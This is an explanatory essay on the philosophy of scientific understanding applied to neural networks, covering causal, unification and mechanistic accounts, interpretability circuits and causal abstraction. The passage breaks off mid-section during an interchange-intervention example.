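# Does understanding a learned model require a causal account? Causes, mathematics, unification and purpose in scientific understanding

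## What is it to understand something, and what is there to understand in a learned model?

To understand something is to grasp how or why it is as it is, well enough to answer new questions about it. Most people know that the tides rise and fall, but fewer can say what would happen to them if the Moon were twice as far away. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers of science have disagreed about what understanding requires beyond knowing that something is so. Many say it requires knowledge of causes. Others say that general laws, mathematical necessity, practical skill or fitness for a purpose can be enough.

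Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image classifiers, give this dispute a new test case. Their behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure has set and that no programmer wrote. Researchers can read and change every one of those numbers, and they still understand large networks poorly. What would people have to grasp in order to understand such a learned model? (Whether the models themselves understand anything is a separate matter.)

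An explanation is an answer to a why-question or a how-question. Philosophers call the thing it explains the explanandum, which can be a fact, an ability or a pattern. Explanations are the usual way to understand something, though some philosophers think there are others.

### Knowing that, understanding why, understanding a subject

*Understanding* (Grimm, 2009) starts from three sentences: "Mary understands that her class starts in an hour," "Mary understands why the coffee spilled," and "Mary understands the New York City subway system." The first means little more than that she knows when class starts. The other two describe something else. Epistemologists call the second understanding-why and the third, which concerns a whole subject or system, objectual understanding.

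In a café, a woman's knee knocks her table and her coffee spills. Someone who watched it happen can say whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, and whether it would have spilled with no knock. Someone who only hears from a reliable witness that the knock caused the spill also knows the cause, but might be unable to answer either question. Grimm grants that in practice nearly everyone could answer, since nearly everyone has handled cups. But he argues that this ability takes mental work beyond accepting the testimony, so he rejects the view of some philosophers that understanding why something happened is simply knowing the right answer. The gap between knowing a cause and understanding it is more obvious with unfamiliar things. If an expert tells you that a network misread a photograph because of one particular neuron in its ninth layer, you can repeat the sentence but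 do very little else with it.

A person may know the subway's history and every route and still not know how it works, meaning how its parts depend on one another. Grimm suggests that understanding why one thing happened is a small version of the same accomplishment, since it also involves seeing what the outcome depended on. But a researcher might see exactly why a network gave one answer and have no idea how the rest of it works.

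Most philosophers think you can understand why a single event happened only if the account you grasp is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* reports the standard view that if you believe an arsonist burned your house down when faulty wiring was the cause, you do not understand why it burned. It is less clear whether understanding a whole subject requires a true account. Copernicus wrongly held that the Earth goes round the Sun in a circle, yet he understood the planets better than earlier astronomers did. A person can also hold in mind only a simplified account of a large network, so requiring every part of the account to be exactly true would make it impossible to understand the network.

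Understanding also requires a person who understands, whereas a theory can explain a phenomenon without one, as de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) point out in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*. This makes it easy to confuse understanding with the feeling of understanding. A man who thinks he is psychic might see a stranger trip and conclude that he caused the fall. It makes sense to him, but he understands nothing about it. Philosophers disagree about whether this "aha" feeling has any value as evidence. Petri Ylikoski thinks it does harm, because people feel they understand more deeply than they do. Grimm defends it as a fallible guide: the feeling tends to come when new information fits one's other beliefs, so it is about as trustworthy as those beliefs. Few people have well-tested background beliefs about neural networks, so Grimm's defence gives them little reason to trust the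 feeling there. It is better to test understanding objectively, as Michael Scriven recommended in 1962, noting that teachers do this all the time in examinations.

### Hempel's model, the flagpole and the hexed salt

The first detailed modern theory of explanation did not define explanation in terms of causes. Hempel and Oppenheim proposed it in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), and philosophers now call it the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). On this model, an explanation is an argument. In the schema Hempel gave in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), the premises are general laws L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ and statements of particular fact C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ, and the conclusion is a sentence E describing the explanandum, the thing to be explained. The premises must be true, E must follow from them logically, and the derivation must require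 at least one of the laws.

On Hempel's account, one explains why a balloon swelled by citing the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure, together with the fact that someone heated this gas at constant pressure. A true generalization that isn't a law is not enough. If every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald, that does not explain why any one member is bald. Hempel could not say to his own satisfaction what separates laws from such accidental truths, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, no later criterion has won general acceptance.

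Hempel held that such arguments produce understanding by showing that, given the laws and the circumstances, the event was to be expected. For statistical laws, he required only that the premises make the event highly probable. He set aside understanding in any more personal sense as a matter for psychology. The model also suited philosophers who distrusted talk of causes unless they could restate it as talk of observable regularities.

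Two short examples did great damage to Hempel's account. In the first, a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow is 10 ÷ tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres long. This derivation meets Hempel's conditions, and it does seem to explain the length of the shadow. But the height of the pole can also be derived from the length of the shadow, using the same laws and the same position of the sun. This second derivation meets the conditions equally well, yet nobody thinks that the shadow explains the height of the pole.

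The other example is Henry Kyburg's, from 1965. A witch hexes some table salt by touching it with her wand, and the salt dissolves when someone puts it in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, without exception. We can therefore deduce that this sample will dissolve from something that looks like a law and a true statement about the sample, even though the hex has nothing to do with why the salt dissolves.

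According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Wesley Salmon thought both derivations fail because they leave out causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the reverse: sawing the pole in half shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end leaves the pole unchanged. The hex doesn't cause the salt to dissolve, since unhexed salt dissolves too. Requiring explanations to cite causes repairs both failures, though they are quite different, and I think this was a fair reason for many philosophers to see causal theories as the natural successor.

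Not everyone drew this conclusion. One can keep Hempel's derivations and add a requirement that rules out the bad ones, which is roughly what defenders of unification do. Those who appeal to causes must still explain what gives causation its direction. Woodward traces it to patterns of statistical independence in the world, but Elliott and Lange (2021), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, dispute this.

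The main answers now on offer to the question of what understanding requires are these:

- Causes: one must know which factors make a difference to an outcome and how it would change if they changed, an idea that James Woodward has developed furthest.
- Mathematics: some things are as they are because of a theorem or a mathematical constraint, and Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, reads explanations of learned models in this non-causal way.
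- Unification: we understand more when we can derive many phenomena from a few laws or, in Philip Kitcher's version, a few patterns of argument.
- Purpose: what counts as understanding depends on who is asking and what they want to do, and Henk de Regt ties it to whether scientists can use a theory with skill.

### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Its inputs are numbers that represent, for example, the brightness of pixels or pieces of words. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results to a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice of function keeps positive totals as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which stay fixed once training is over. The numbers that the neurons produce are called activations,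 and they depend on the input.

A network with two such neurons is enough to show the parts. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1. Neuron A adds them. Neuron B adds them, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with 0. The output is A's activation minus twice B's.

| Inputs | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

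The network detects whether exactly one of its inputs is on. Anyone could write these weights by hand, but in a learned model, training finds them. Suppose the weight from B to the output were −1 instead of the correct −2. For the inputs 1, 1, the output would then be 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. The squared error is 1, and by calculus it rises at a rate of 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 as the weight rises. So the training program lowers the weight by a small fraction of that rate. With a fraction of 0.1, the weight goes from −1 to −1.2 and the output falls to 0.8. After ten such steps, the weight is about −1.89.

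Real training does this to all the parameters at once, over vast numbers of examples, usually starting from random values. Trott (2026), in *How a model got its weights*, describes this process in language models, where each adjustment should make the network slightly better at predicting the next piece of text. The engineers choose the number of layers, the type of function and the data, but training sets the weights, which the engineers cannot foresee in a large network.

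Both of Hempel's awkward cases arise in this toy model. We can derive B's activation from the output of 0 and A's activation of 2: (2 − 0) ÷ 2 = 1. The arithmetic is exact, but it runs from effect to cause, like deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow, because the output comes last in the calculation and has no effect on B. Now suppose a third neuron, C, copies B's activation and has a weight of zero to the output. The output is 0 whenever C is active, but deleting C would not change the output, so C is as irrelevant as the hex in the hexed salt example. Someone who only recorded activations could not tell B from C, because their records would be identical.

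### What one may want explained

Someone who asks "Why does the model do that?" may want to understand different things. One is a single output, such as why this network gave 0 for the inputs 1, 1. (B's contribution cancelled A's.) Another is an ability, such as how the network tells "exactly one" from the other cases, or how a language model adds numbers or translates from French. A third is the entire trained model, understood in the way that Mary understands the subway. With only two neurons, this hardly goes beyond explaining the ability. Nobody has come close to doing it for a model with billions of parameters and thousands of abilities.

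One may also ask why training yields such a model at all. Even in the toy network, doubling the weights going into A and halving the weight coming out of it leaves the output unchanged for every input. So a complete account of how the finished network works does not explain why training arrived at these weights rather than others that would have done as well. Trott's argument for studying training is a reason to take that question seriously.

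*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, draws on the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience to classify explanations of language models more finely, along four axes. The first is the level of organization, which might be single neurons, groups of neurons working together, or the behaviour of the whole model. The second is the mode of analysis, such as taking a network apart or proving statistical theorems about learning. The third is temporal scope, which might be one run of a trained model or the months of training that produced it. The fourth is scope of generalization, which might be one model or every model of a certain kind.

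The paper applies the scheme to two much-studied phenomena. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. In grokking, a network first gets only its training examples right, as if it had memorized them, and starts to get new ones right only after much more training. The axes are especially useful for grokking. One account might identify the parts of the finished network that produce its correct answers, while another explains why those parts took so long to form. The two can look like competitors, but they differ in temporal scope and may both be correct. Some of the disagreement between causal and non-causal views of explanation may likewise be only apparent, though how much can only be settled case by case.

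### Understanding the world by means of a model

Scientists often train a network because they want to learn about something else, such as a disease. Understanding the network is different from using it to understand the disease, and Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the second requires surprisingly little of the first. She observes that a climate scientist whose program computes factorials does not need to know which of two standard procedures it uses. The implementation of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation does not matter either. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The coins end up segregated whether one runs the model on a computer or a chessboard.

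It did matter whether real people move house for such reasons. Until there was evidence on that, Schelling had a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how segregation could come about. Sullivan's term for this problem is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific support for the connection between a model and what it models.

Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Its link is strong, because doctors already know a good deal about how melanoma looks. Another, called deep patient, used the records of some 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical conditions, with accuracy 15% better than before. Its link is weaker, because nobody knows why many of the patterns it relies on are associated with the diseases. The third predicted from dating-site photographs whether people were gay or straight. Given five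 photographs of each person, it correctly picked which of two people was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan concludes that opacity is not what prevents understanding, because the three networks provide such different degrees of it despite being about equally opaque.

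Critics have replied that the comparison with factorials fails because we know what a factorial is before any computer calculates one, whereas nobody has an independent description of the function that a trained network computes. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, too many to list. More seriously, nobody fully knows why such networks do well on new data. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on training images and found that standard networks could learn the nonsense labels perfectly. So these networks can simply memorize their training data, and the theory of the time did not explain their success with real labels. Without such an explanation, a network may be right for the wrong reasons, and then we learn little from it about why anything in the world happens. The critics accept Sullivan's claim for weaker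 kinds of understanding, such as finding correlations worth a closer look, but not for understanding why.

I find the critics persuasive on their central point, that the link and the model cannot be judged entirely separately, and Sullivan's own example supports them. Deep Patient did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected that it had relied on how often doctors ordered tests, which is no guide when everyone gets the test at a routine check-up. That suspicion casts doubt on both the link and what the network computes. In Sullivan's favour, the makers formed it from the pattern of errors, without examining the network's internal workings.

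Sullivan's later paper, *Do ML models represent their targets?*, treats learned models as highly idealized toy models, like Schelling's board, which proposes a mechanism but lacks data. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks this comparison is misleading because learned models are derived from data and don't propose a mechanism. A learned model can show that one thing carries information about another without showing which causes connect them. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty" and classes learned models as phenomenological models, which capture a regularity without saying what produces it. On this view, learned models offer fewer explanations than Sullivan claims, even of the how-possibly kind.

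*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) still treats language models as how-possibly explanations of human language, and counts it in their favour when networks with different designs and training data behave alike. It also describes a stricter standard from Carl Craver and David Kaplan, on which a model explains a system only if at least some of the model's variables and dependencies correspond to parts and causal relations in that system. Applying this standard to a language model and a human speaker would require knowing what the language model's parts are and what they do. On this point, Sullivan agrees with the critics that opacity is an obstacle to understanding how the network itself works.

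## If every number in a model can be read and changed, why is it not already understood?

Neuroscientists can record only a small share of a brain's neurons at once, and they can rarely change one without disturbing its neighbours. People who study neural networks have neither problem, yet they still understand large networks poorly. This suggests an argument against equating understanding with knowledge of causes:

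1. A network's weights, together with the program that runs them, form a complete and exact causal model of it, and researchers can carry out any intervention on it.
2. Researchers who have all this still do not understand the network.
3. So having a complete causal model of something is not enough for understanding it.

The weights and the program form a causal model. They specify how each activation is computed from earlier numbers, so anyone who sets an activation to zero can compute exactly what changes. As Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, a network consists entirely of mathematics and code, so there is no risk, as there is in physics, that the equations misdescribe it. But the model is complete only about the individual numbers in the finished network. It does not identify "the part that recognizes ears", if there is such a part, or describe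 the training that produced the weights. Researchers can also carry out any one intervention but not all of them, since even a network of 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹ different sets of neurons to switch off.

Researchers can inspect a neural network fully, but Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how these networks work. Stronger evidence than this feeling is that they cannot say how a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. Six years later, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the study of networks' internal mechanisms "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework.

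A person who has the weights can get an answer to any what-if question by running the program. This does not show that the person understands the model, even if answering new questions is the mark of understanding, because the computer produces the answers. The person is like Grimm's listener in the café, who can find out what a harder knock would have done only by asking the witness again.

The conclusion is harder to assess, because "having" a causal model could mean possessing it, like a file on a disk, or grasping it. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, shows that someone can possess an explanation without grasping it. A block slides down a slope partly because the slope pushes back on it. A physics student may learn by rote to draw this force, know that the explanation is correct and get every exam question about slopes right, but still not see why the force is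 there.

A defender of causal accounts can therefore accept the argument and reply that understanding means grasping a causal model, which nobody does for a large network. The two-neuron network that detects whether exactly one of its inputs is on supports this reply, because its weights are the same kind of information as the billions in a language model, and anyone can grasp them. So the argument shows that having complete causal information is not enough for understanding, but it does not show that some other kind of information is missing. It also doesn't settle whether understanding requires a causal account, since such an account could be necessary without being sufficient.

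### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

It would help to look at a system that is just as open to inspection and that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017) chose one for *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, the MOS 6502 chip, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's games console. A group called Visual6502 had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording studied the simulated chip as a neuroscientist would study an animal, treating three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

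In one experiment they disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each one's input high, which left it permanently on. They then checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

The chip's transistors make up simple components, such as circuits that add two numbers, and no component is specific to any game. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the 186 that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors. A neuroscientist might well reason the same way after finding a cell whose loss abolished a single behaviour, and call it the cell for that behaviour. Jonas and Kording think the pattern would probably not carry over to other games.

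Yet the finding is true and causal, since forcing one of those transistors on does stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two games running. It is almost no help, though, in predicting what other changes to the chip would do.

Methods that only observed the chip were misleading in other ways. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show was directly related to brightness. They also tried Granger causality, a statistical method that tests for influence by checking whether one signal helps predict another. It correctly found that the chip's registers, which hold numbers, affect its accumulator, which holds results, but for the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

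Students of electrical engineering learn a different account. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding the contents of two registers, say), and fetches the next. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. This account leaves out nearly every individual transistor, but it is still causal. So the chip doesn't support the view that causal information is the wrong kind for understanding. The experiments produced causal facts about parts that were too small and outcomes that were too coarse. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have taught them more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was executing, or had already known that chips contain adders and looked for them.

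This offers only limited reassurance about neural networks. A small team designed the 6502 in modules, so a good description of it existed before anyone examined it under a microscope. Nobody designed the inner workings of a trained network, and there may be no comparable description of them.

### Understanding how a network is made

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that no such description exists for the most capable networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They propose that, at least for now, people understand a network best through what produces it: its architecture, its training objective, the learning rule that adjusts its weights, and the data.

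Their argument depends on compressibility. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, though instruction books have long tried to provide one. Networks that classify photographs seem more like Go. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the compressed versions.

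Lillicrap and Kording think trained networks are hard to understand because the world is full of facts that no general principle implies. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. Any system that knows about balloons has to store such facts one by one. Temperature can summarize a gas without tracking each atom because the atoms are interchangeable. But each cell in a brain may be unique, with a history that goes back to birth, and the weights of a trained network are not interchangeable either.

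This proposal has a good practical case. Someone who knows the architecture, the objective and the learning rule can build variants and apply them to new problems. With only the finished weights, they could do little beyond the original task. The proposal also still relies on causal explanation, since it identifies what caused the network to have its weights.

People understand a network's architecture, objective and learning rule, but these do not explain how the finished network distinguishes cats from dogs, as Lillicrap and Kording admit, or why it got a particular photograph wrong. By their own account, most of the information in the weights comes from the data, and no one can usefully take in a million photographs. Chiyuan Zhang's experiments with shuffled labels show that the same architecture, objective and learning rule can produce a network that recognizes new photographs or one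 that has merely memorized meaningless labels. Only the data differ, so the other three cannot explain the contrast.

Even knowing everything about how a model was trained may not be enough to understand it. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considered artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and every training example, and it treated what it would mean to understand them as an open question.

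The compressibility argument is also limited to descriptions that would let someone rebuild the entire network's performance. One ability could have a short description even if the whole network does not. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this in the brain, where they expect good models of simple functions such as the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves. They also grant that researchers may one day find a compact language for describing trained networks.

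### What a complete model might lack

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" in his writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowledge. The opacity is essential if people could never know them all, given their limits. Large networks are opaque to everyone in this sense. Just reading a billion weights, at one per second, would take almost 32 years.

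Humphreys's definition makes opacity relative to a person, which explains how a network can be fully open to inspection and still opaque. Whether it must stay opaque depends on which elements are relevant. If every multiplication matters, a large network will always be opaque to everyone, but if a few hundred facts about it are enough, it is opaque only until someone finds them.

David Marr's work on vision offers one way to decide what is relevant. He and Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure and the internal representations it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The two-neuron network has a description at each:

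- Computational: it detects whether exactly one input is on.
- Algorithmic: it counts the inputs that are on, then cancels the count if both are.
- Implementation: neurons A and B do the arithmetic with their particular weights and constants.

A complete list of weights and operations belongs to the implementation level. For the chip, engineers can also describe the other two levels. For a large network, people often know roughly what problem it solves but not the algorithm it uses. Nguyen doubts that there is always such an algorithm to find. He argues that researchers in mature sciences can usually tell whether a question is about atoms or about cells. In deep learning, it is often unclear whether to look for an answer in single neurons, the interactions of layers, the training process or the data. There may also be no description short enough for people to follow.

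Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree that neurons and weights often don't correspond to meaningful roles, but they are more hopeful. They think it is a mistake to look for one true way to divide up a network. Biologists find mechanisms at the level of organs, cells and molecules. Networks can also be studied at different levels, and the best choice depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. Causal abstraction, a way of checking a simple causal model against a more detailed one, makes the idea of levels precise.

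In *Depth* (2008), Strevens decides what is relevant in a different way. He starts with a causal model from which the event to be explained follows. He then removes every detail he can, or makes it less specific, as long as the event still follows. The causes that remain are the ones that made a difference, and only they belong in the explanation.

Suppose we want to explain why the two-neuron network gives an output below 0.5, which we read as "no", when both inputs are on. We can leave out an idle neuron such as C, just as we can leave out the hex when explaining why hexed salt dissolves. We also don't need the exact weight of −2 from neuron B. A's activation is 2 and B's is 1, so the output is 2 plus that weight, and any weight below −1.5 gives a "no". This explanation is shorter than the full model and covers many networks with slightly different weights.

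On Strevens's view, then, we get an explanation by starting with a complete causal model and removing much of its detail. This is the best reply to the three-step argument on behalf of causal accounts, because it identifies something causal that researchers lack. But the reply works only if much of the detail can be removed. If a network's answer depended on millions of weights, each making a small difference, Strevens's procedure would leave an explanation that nobody could grasp.

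### The cost of finding a small circuit

The search for circuits is the closest thing in interpretability research to Strevens's procedure. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and the connections between them, and it is sufficient for a behaviour if it produces that behaviour without the rest of the network. An obvious way to find a small sufficient circuit is to delete neurons one at a time, restoring any whose deletion changes the behaviour.

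A toy example in Hadad, Katz and Bassan's *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows the trouble with deleting parts one at a time. A network has two inputs and six parts, and its output is 1 when an odd number of the parts are 1. Part one copies the second input. Parts two and three both copy the first input. Parts four and five are each 1 when exactly one input is 1, and part six is always 0. The matching pairs cancel, so the output always equals the second input. Deleting part six doesn't change the output, but after that, deleting any other single part makes the output wrong for some inputs. The method therefore stops with five parts, although part one alone would produce the same output. Jonas and Kording's experiment has the same limitation, since disabling single transistors cannot show what happens when two fail together.

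Even a cleverer method almost certainly could not always find the smallest circuit quickly. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. This means no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

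One of their proofs uses a problem known to be hard, finding a group of *k* people in a social network who all know one another. It turns any social network into a neural network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The neural network has a sufficient circuit of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2 neurons exactly when the social network contains such a group. For a group of three, that is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also give a fast method for finding these groups, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

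Settling for an approximate answer does not help much. Under similar assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to the smallest in percentage terms. In a follow-up, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), the same three researchers showed that limiting a network to a few layers does not remove the difficulty, and that finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had reached a similar conclusion about brains, that finding circuits would stay hard even with a complete map and the power to observe and disturb every part.

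These proofs show that full access to a neural network does not guarantee that it is easy to analyse, but they do not show that networks are beyond understanding. They concern the worst case, and neural networks built to encode social networks may be harder to analyse than trained ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes analysis easier, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They write that their results "should not paralyze efforts" at interpretation. The single-input problem also belongs to a class for which general-purpose solvers often work well in practice.

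An easier goal is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. Finding one is fast. The whole network produces the behaviour and an empty one does not, so if you remove neurons in a fixed order, the behaviour must fail at some point. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 20 tests for a network of a million neurons. But the circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Popular search methods are well suited to finding such circuits, which may explain why their results are so uneven.

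Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in small image classifiers using software that can prove a statement about every image in a continuous range. Ordinary methods test only a sample, and the circuits they found stayed close to the full network throughout a small neighbourhood of the test images in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The circuits found with proofs did so in every case and were only slightly larger. But for one set of small colour photographs, each search with proofs took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second with sampling, and the proof software cannot yet handle the most advanced models.

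Even a circuit proven to be the smallest possible would still be a list of neurons and weights. Someone with a list of exactly the transistors that the 6502 uses for addition would still have to work out that they add.

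## What does a causal account of a model say, and how is it tested?

To find out that a group of transistors adds, one has to know how the result would change if the input numbers were different, not just that the chip fails without those transistors. James Woodward built a general theory of explanation around knowing how results would change in this way, and philosophers who write about neural networks often start from his theory.

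### Woodward's theory

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, begins with a long, straight wire that carries an even positive charge. Physicists can derive the strength of the electric field at a distance r from the wire:

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

Here λ is the charge per metre and ε₀ is a constant. The derivation meets Hempel's conditions, but Woodward thinks it explains the field for a different reason, which is that anyone with the formula can work out what the field would be if things were different. Doubling the charge would double the field, and moving twice as far away would halve it. The same method, adding up the contributions of many short pieces of wire, also works for a wire bent into a circle or wound into a coil. The derivation also shows what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron. Woodward says that results like these answer "what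 if things had been different" questions, and he holds that answering a range of such questions is both necessary and sufficient for explanation.

Not every "what if" counts. A fall in air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and also brings a storm. In one sense, there would have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen, yet the barometer does not explain the storm. Woodward therefore considers only what would happen if the reading changed through an intervention. Suppose we want to know whether X causes Y, and I is some process that changes X. Ideally, I should meet three conditions:

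1. I changes X, and the change in X is entirely due to I.
2. If I changes Y at all, it does so only through X. It does not act on Y directly, alter Y's other causes, or alter how those causes affect Y. The same goes for whatever caused I.
3. I is not correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those on the path that runs from I through X to Y.

The first condition rules out cases where a barometer needle keeps responding to the air while someone pushes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* has examples that break the other two. In one, a doctor gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because they expect to. Giving the drug affected recovery through the patients' expectations rather than the drug itself, which breaks the second condition. In the other, an experimenter checks the air pressure and sets the barometer to match. Storms follow low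 settings only because the settings are correlated with the pressure, which breaks the third condition.

Nobody has to carry out the intervention, or even be able to. For example, the Moon's gravity causes the tides although no one can move the Moon. Woodward accepts that the conditions use causal words and so cannot define causation in terms of something simpler. Testing whether X causes Y requires knowing some other causal facts, but not already knowing whether X causes Y.

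Woodward also replaces Hempel's requirement of laws with a weaker one, invariance. A generalization is invariant if it continues to hold under some interventions on the factors it mentions. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" is not invariant, because putting a penny in my pocket will not turn it into a dime. Woodward (2000) adds that invariance comes in degrees and that a generalization can be invariant within a domain while having exceptions outside it. This makes the theory easier to apply to trained networks than Hempel's. Nobody knows any laws about how a particular chatbot adds numbers, but there may be a regularity that holds under many changes to its inputs and activations.

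In the two-neuron network from earlier, for example, the output is 0 when both inputs are on. Setting neuron B to 0 raises the output to 2, whereas setting the idle neuron C to 0 changes nothing. The rule "output = A − 2B" holds whatever values we give A and B. The rule "when A is 2 and C is 1, the output is 0" is true of every ordinary run, but it fails if we change B alone.

Researchers can meet Woodward's conditions almost perfectly when X is a single activation, because a program can overwrite one number without changing anything else upstream. The conditions are harder to meet when X is something like "the model's estimate of whether a film review is positive". Overwriting the activations that carry this estimate might also alter the information they carry about the film's genre. The output could then change because of the altered genre information, which would violate the second condition.

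### Parts, activities and organization

Another group of philosophers, the mechanists, say more about the form a causal account should take. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner describe a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies the parts of a system, how they affect one another, and how their organization produces the thing to be explained. Biologists explain the heart and the cell this way.

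Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that sufficiently complex AI systems are best studied as biologists study organisms. In their account, researchers break an ability into simpler functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part of the system (localization), and use what they have learned to put the system back together (recomposition). They repeat these activities as their hypotheses improve. In the two-neuron network, for example, we can say that neuron A counts the active inputs and neuron B detects when both are on. Recomposing them shows why organization matters. If B's weight to the output were +2 instead of −2, both neurons would do the same jobs, but the output for two active inputs would be 4 instead of 0.

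Kästner and Crook's main example of the benefits is CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that accompanied them online. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Nobody expected this from ordinary reliability tests. A method that highlights the most influential part of the image would pick out the label, but would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied CLIP's internal workings found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook hope that such findings will add up to an understanding of how a whole system works, but the CLIP example only uses one kind of neuron to explain one kind of mistake.

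Woodward's theory does not require an account of parts. Someone who lengthens a line of text and finds that a language model becomes more likely to start a new line has learned something causal without looking inside the model. Mechanists want to know what happens inside the model between the change in the text and the change in its output.

### Testing an account by swapping values

A causal account of what happens between a network's input and output is usually much simpler than the network, so researchers need a way to check the account against it. They can use causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021.

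Suppose a network reads three digits, a, b and c, and always outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that it adds a and b first, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds c. This hypothesis combines a small causal model, with an intermediate variable S = a + b and an output S + c, and a claim about which neurons store S. Checking the network's answers cannot confirm the hypothesis, because a network that added b and c first would give the same answers.

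An interchange intervention tests the account further. We run the network on (1, 2, 3) and get 6. Then we run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations of the chosen neurons, which should stand for 4 + 5 = 9. We then run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but partway through we overwrite those neurons with the recorded activations. If the account is right, the network will add 9 and 3 and output 12, which is not the correct sum for either input.

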